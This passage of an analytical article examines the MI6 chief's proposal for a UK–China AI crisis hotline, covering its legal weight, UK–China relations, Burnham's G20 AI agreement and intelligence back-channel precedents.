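Lin's article quotes AI researchers, but they were not reacting to the speech. Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger said Coxon was right. Both men evidently share some of Metreweli's fears, but that doesn't mean either thinks a hotline to Beijing would help much.

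China specialists, British critics of engagement with Beijing and the Conservatives seem to have published nothing about the hotline in those two days. The Conservatives could not easily object in principle to discussing AI with China, because one of their own prime ministers, Rishi Sunak, invited China to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. But his predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to withdraw that invitation, so some Conservatives might well oppose a hotline if ministers formally proposed one.

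### What does the speech commit Britain to?

The proposal doesn't legally commit Britain to anything. International law can treat a public promise by a president, prime minister or foreign minister as binding if the speaker clearly meant it to be. The International Court of Justice reached that conclusion in 1974 about French promises to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Metreweli holds none of those offices, and her phrase "we can agree" isn't a promise. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, MI6 works under the authority of the foreign secretary.

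Politically, the speech carries more weight because the Foreign Office published it jointly with MI6. The department is responsible for relations with China and is unlikely to have published an offer to Beijing that its ministers opposed. Most likely, they were content for the MI6 chief to raise the idea but had not yet decided to pursue it. This approach lets a government see how others react without exposing a minister to a rebuff. If Beijing responds warmly, the foreign secretary can then make a formal proposal.

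The closest thing to a follow-up was an interview with Peter Wilson, the British ambassador to China, which the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV published on 7 December as *英国驻华大使：伯纳姆延续对华接触政策* (2026). Wilson said Britain very much hoped to strengthen cooperation with China on AI safety, and named the G20 as the place to do it. He does not mention a hotline in the published interview, though he may have recorded it before Metreweli spoke.

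The guardrails Burnham announced on 30 November, which EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes as a proposed "Manchester Compact", also correspond to three of Metreweli's four points. However, Burnham was asking developers to report incidents, while Metreweli wanted an arrangement between governments as well. His plan does not include a crisis hotline, so that is the part of her proposal with the least visible support from the prime minister.

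If ministers wanted a hotline, they could move quickly, but the main difficulty would be getting China to sign. Parliament normally has 21 sitting days to object to a treaty before the government ratifies it, but a memorandum of understanding that creates no legal duties is exempt. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, ten weeks after signing a memorandum.

### Warmer relations and constant accusations

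Britain's relations with China improved in 2026. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, visited in January, and Burnham promised continuity after replacing him in July. Burnham and Xi Jinping spoke by telephone on 8 September. Xi told him that their countries had more common interests than differences and could cooperate on technology, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests* (2026). They also discussed Hong Kong, human rights and Russia's war in Ukraine. Xi asked for closer coordination in the G20 and other bodies, according to the Chinese account reported in *Xi holds phone talks with British PM* (Chen, 2026). That request helps Burnham's plan.

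Trade gives Britain another reason to keep relations with China calm. Phoenix TV reports that the two countries traded $103.7 billion in goods in 2025, and that Britain's chancellor had called it foolish to stop engaging with China, as some Americans wanted.

But British officials have kept accusing China of spying and hacking, which Chinese officials deny. In its annual report, Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, judged it "highly likely" that China would routinely use AI for hacking by 2028. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied on 4 November that Britain was using hacking allegations as a pretext to curb China's AI development. She said this kind of accusation "hurts the UK's credibility" in cooperation on AI security, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026).

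Her reply is probably the best clue to how Beijing might receive a British hotline. She didn't rule out cooperation, but she treated it as vulnerable to British accusations. The NCSC would also be an obvious source of technical staff for the British end of the line. If British officials can't publish an assessment of Chinese hacking without putting the line at risk, they will have to choose between warning the public and keeping Beijing willing to talk.

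Mao also said countries should write new rules on AI and cybersecurity at the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). A hotline could exist alongside such rules, but Beijing might prefer to discuss both at the UN, where it has more allies than in the G20.

Britain's position on China is unclear. Starmer's government completed a review of relations with China in 2025 but never published it. Phoenix TV reports that Parliament's business committee accused the government of making its China policy as it went along. The same uncertainty affected a prosecution in 2025 of two men accused of spying for China, which both denied. Prosecutors dropped the case, and the chief prosecutor said the government had not supplied evidence that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences.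 Metreweli called China a "challenge", which leaves open whether Britain considers it a threat.

Britain and China's existing AI dialogue would be a natural place to negotiate a hotline, and would attract much less attention than a summit. British officials could start there with a modest request, such as a named contact on each side.

### The road to Manchester

Burnham's main effort is not the hotlines but the global AI agreement he wants from Britain's G20 presidency. In September he presented Britain as an "honest broker" for that agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Citing The Economist, Sputnik's *媒體：2027年G20峰會主題將是制定人工智能全球標準* (2026) reports that Britain hopes to mediate between China and the United States, using research by AISI, its testing body. Burnham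 admitted that it would be hard to devise controls that both countries would accept.

Burnham has since spoken with more urgency. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him on 30 November as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". That is more cautious than Metreweli's "imminent", but both describe it as getting closer. If he is right, a summit almost a year later is rather late to start preparing for an emergency.

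The day before Metreweli spoke, the Greek news site Enikos summarised a Politico report on the plan in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). According to the summary, Burnham faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and tight deadlines.

G20 leaders' declarations are not binding, and they are usually adopted by consensus. In 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and the other members adopted a declaration over its objections. Burnham could try the same in Manchester, but an agreement on frontier AI without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers. Trump was still opposing global AI rules in November, so the United States might refuse to sign.

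A hotline would be easier to agree on than the compact because it needs only two governments and imposes no rules on companies. Tying the two together would be a mistake because a disagreement over the compact's wording could delay the hotline for months. Still, the presidency should help Metreweli's idea, because British and Chinese officials will have to meet repeatedly during 2027 to prepare the summit. They could discuss a hotline at those meetings without arranging a special visit or explaining to the press why they were talking.

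### Is a spy chief the wrong messenger?

China has good reason to be suspicious of an offer from MI6, whose job includes recruiting Chinese officials to pass it secrets. In 2024 China's Ministry of State Security publicly accused MI6 of recruiting a married couple who worked for the Chinese state. A Chinese official who enthusiastically backed the proposal could come under suspicion at home, and even a cautious one might wonder whether MI6 wanted a hotline mainly to learn how Beijing handles a crisis.

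Her profession could also weaken the message in Britain. People who think the government is too soft on China may ask why the head of an agency that is supposed to watch Beijing is offering to cooperate with it. Others may suspect her of exaggerating the dangers of AI to win a larger role for MI6.

On the other hand, intelligence services have often talked to people their governments would not meet openly. From the 1970s an MI6 officer, Michael Oatley, kept a secret channel open to the Irish Republican Army through a businessman in Derry, Brendan Duddy, while ministers said publicly that they did not negotiate with terrorists. In 2003 MI6 and the CIA negotiated secretly with Libya's intelligence chief before Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

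The closest precedent is a secret visit to Beijing in May 2023 by William Burns, then director of the CIA. China was still refusing meetings between the American and Chinese defence ministers. Burns told Chinese intelligence officials that it was important to keep lines of communication open between the two intelligence services. So an intelligence channel can stay open when a military one has closed, perhaps because neither side has to explain the meeting to the public.

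Secrecy also carries risks, because officials who want to protect a useful contact may do a foreign government favours that they would struggle to defend in Parliament. In 2004, months into MI6's new relationship with Libya, British intelligence contributed to the capture of a Libyan dissident, Abdel Hakim Belhaj, and his pregnant wife. The CIA then delivered them to Muammar Gaddafi's government. Britain apologised to the couple in 2018.

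These cases show that MI6 can plausibly start a conversation with Beijing, but they are poor models for running the hotline, because Oatley and Burns carried messages between a few people who could take weeks to reply. Diplomats and engineers could answer the hotline openly, while MI6 kept a separate private channel for questions that neither government wants to ask officially.

### What could Britain add to an American line?

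AISI is probably Britain's best asset. It has tested leading American companies' models before release. It has also published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so Chinese researchers can run it and compare results without waiting for an agreement. AISI could also help hotline officials judge whether a developer's explanation of an incident makes technical sense, which few governments could do without relying on the developer.

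Britain can also claim some credit for bringing China into the discussion at Bletchley, when several of its allies might have preferred to leave it out. But the claim to be an honest broker is weaker than it sounds. A mediator between the United States and China needs each to believe that it isn't working for the other, and Britain is one of America's closest military and intelligence allies. The two powers also don't need a go-between, since their presidents met three times in 2026. Sputnik even reports that Putin, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen and agreed, without Britain's involvement, that some uses of AI needed attention on security grounds, though the significance of that agreement is unclear.

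Britain also has no leading frontier AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. If one of its models attacked a Chinese network, British officials could reach the engineers quickly, but the US government would want a say in what those officials told China. If the model came from OpenAI or Anthropic, British officials might know little that their American counterparts did not.

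Britain's extensive intelligence sharing with the United States creates a further difficulty, because by long custom neither country passes the other's secrets to a third without permission. If Beijing called London about an AI attack, and the best evidence that the attack was an accident came from an American intercept, the British duty officer would need Washington's consent before answering. This could take hours, and a Chinese official left waiting might reasonably conclude that the British line was just a slower way to reach the Americans.

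A second Western line could serve as a backup if China stopped answering the first. If China answered each line in half of all crises, for unrelated reasons, Western officials would get through on at least one in 75% of crises instead of 50%. But the reasons would often be related. If a quarrel over Taiwan led Xi to silence the American line, he might well silence the British one the same day, and the second line would then be no help. The backup would be most valuable when China was angry only with the United States, so its value would depend on Britain keeping some distance from American policy.

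Britain's case is much stronger when an incident directly involves Britain. If a Chinese open-weight model helped someone attack a British hospital, British investigators would have the logs, AISI could test the model, and Britain could call Beijing without American permission. Likewise, China could call London if its investigators traced an attack to a computer in Manchester. The hotline could begin with cases like these, which would not require Britain to mediate.
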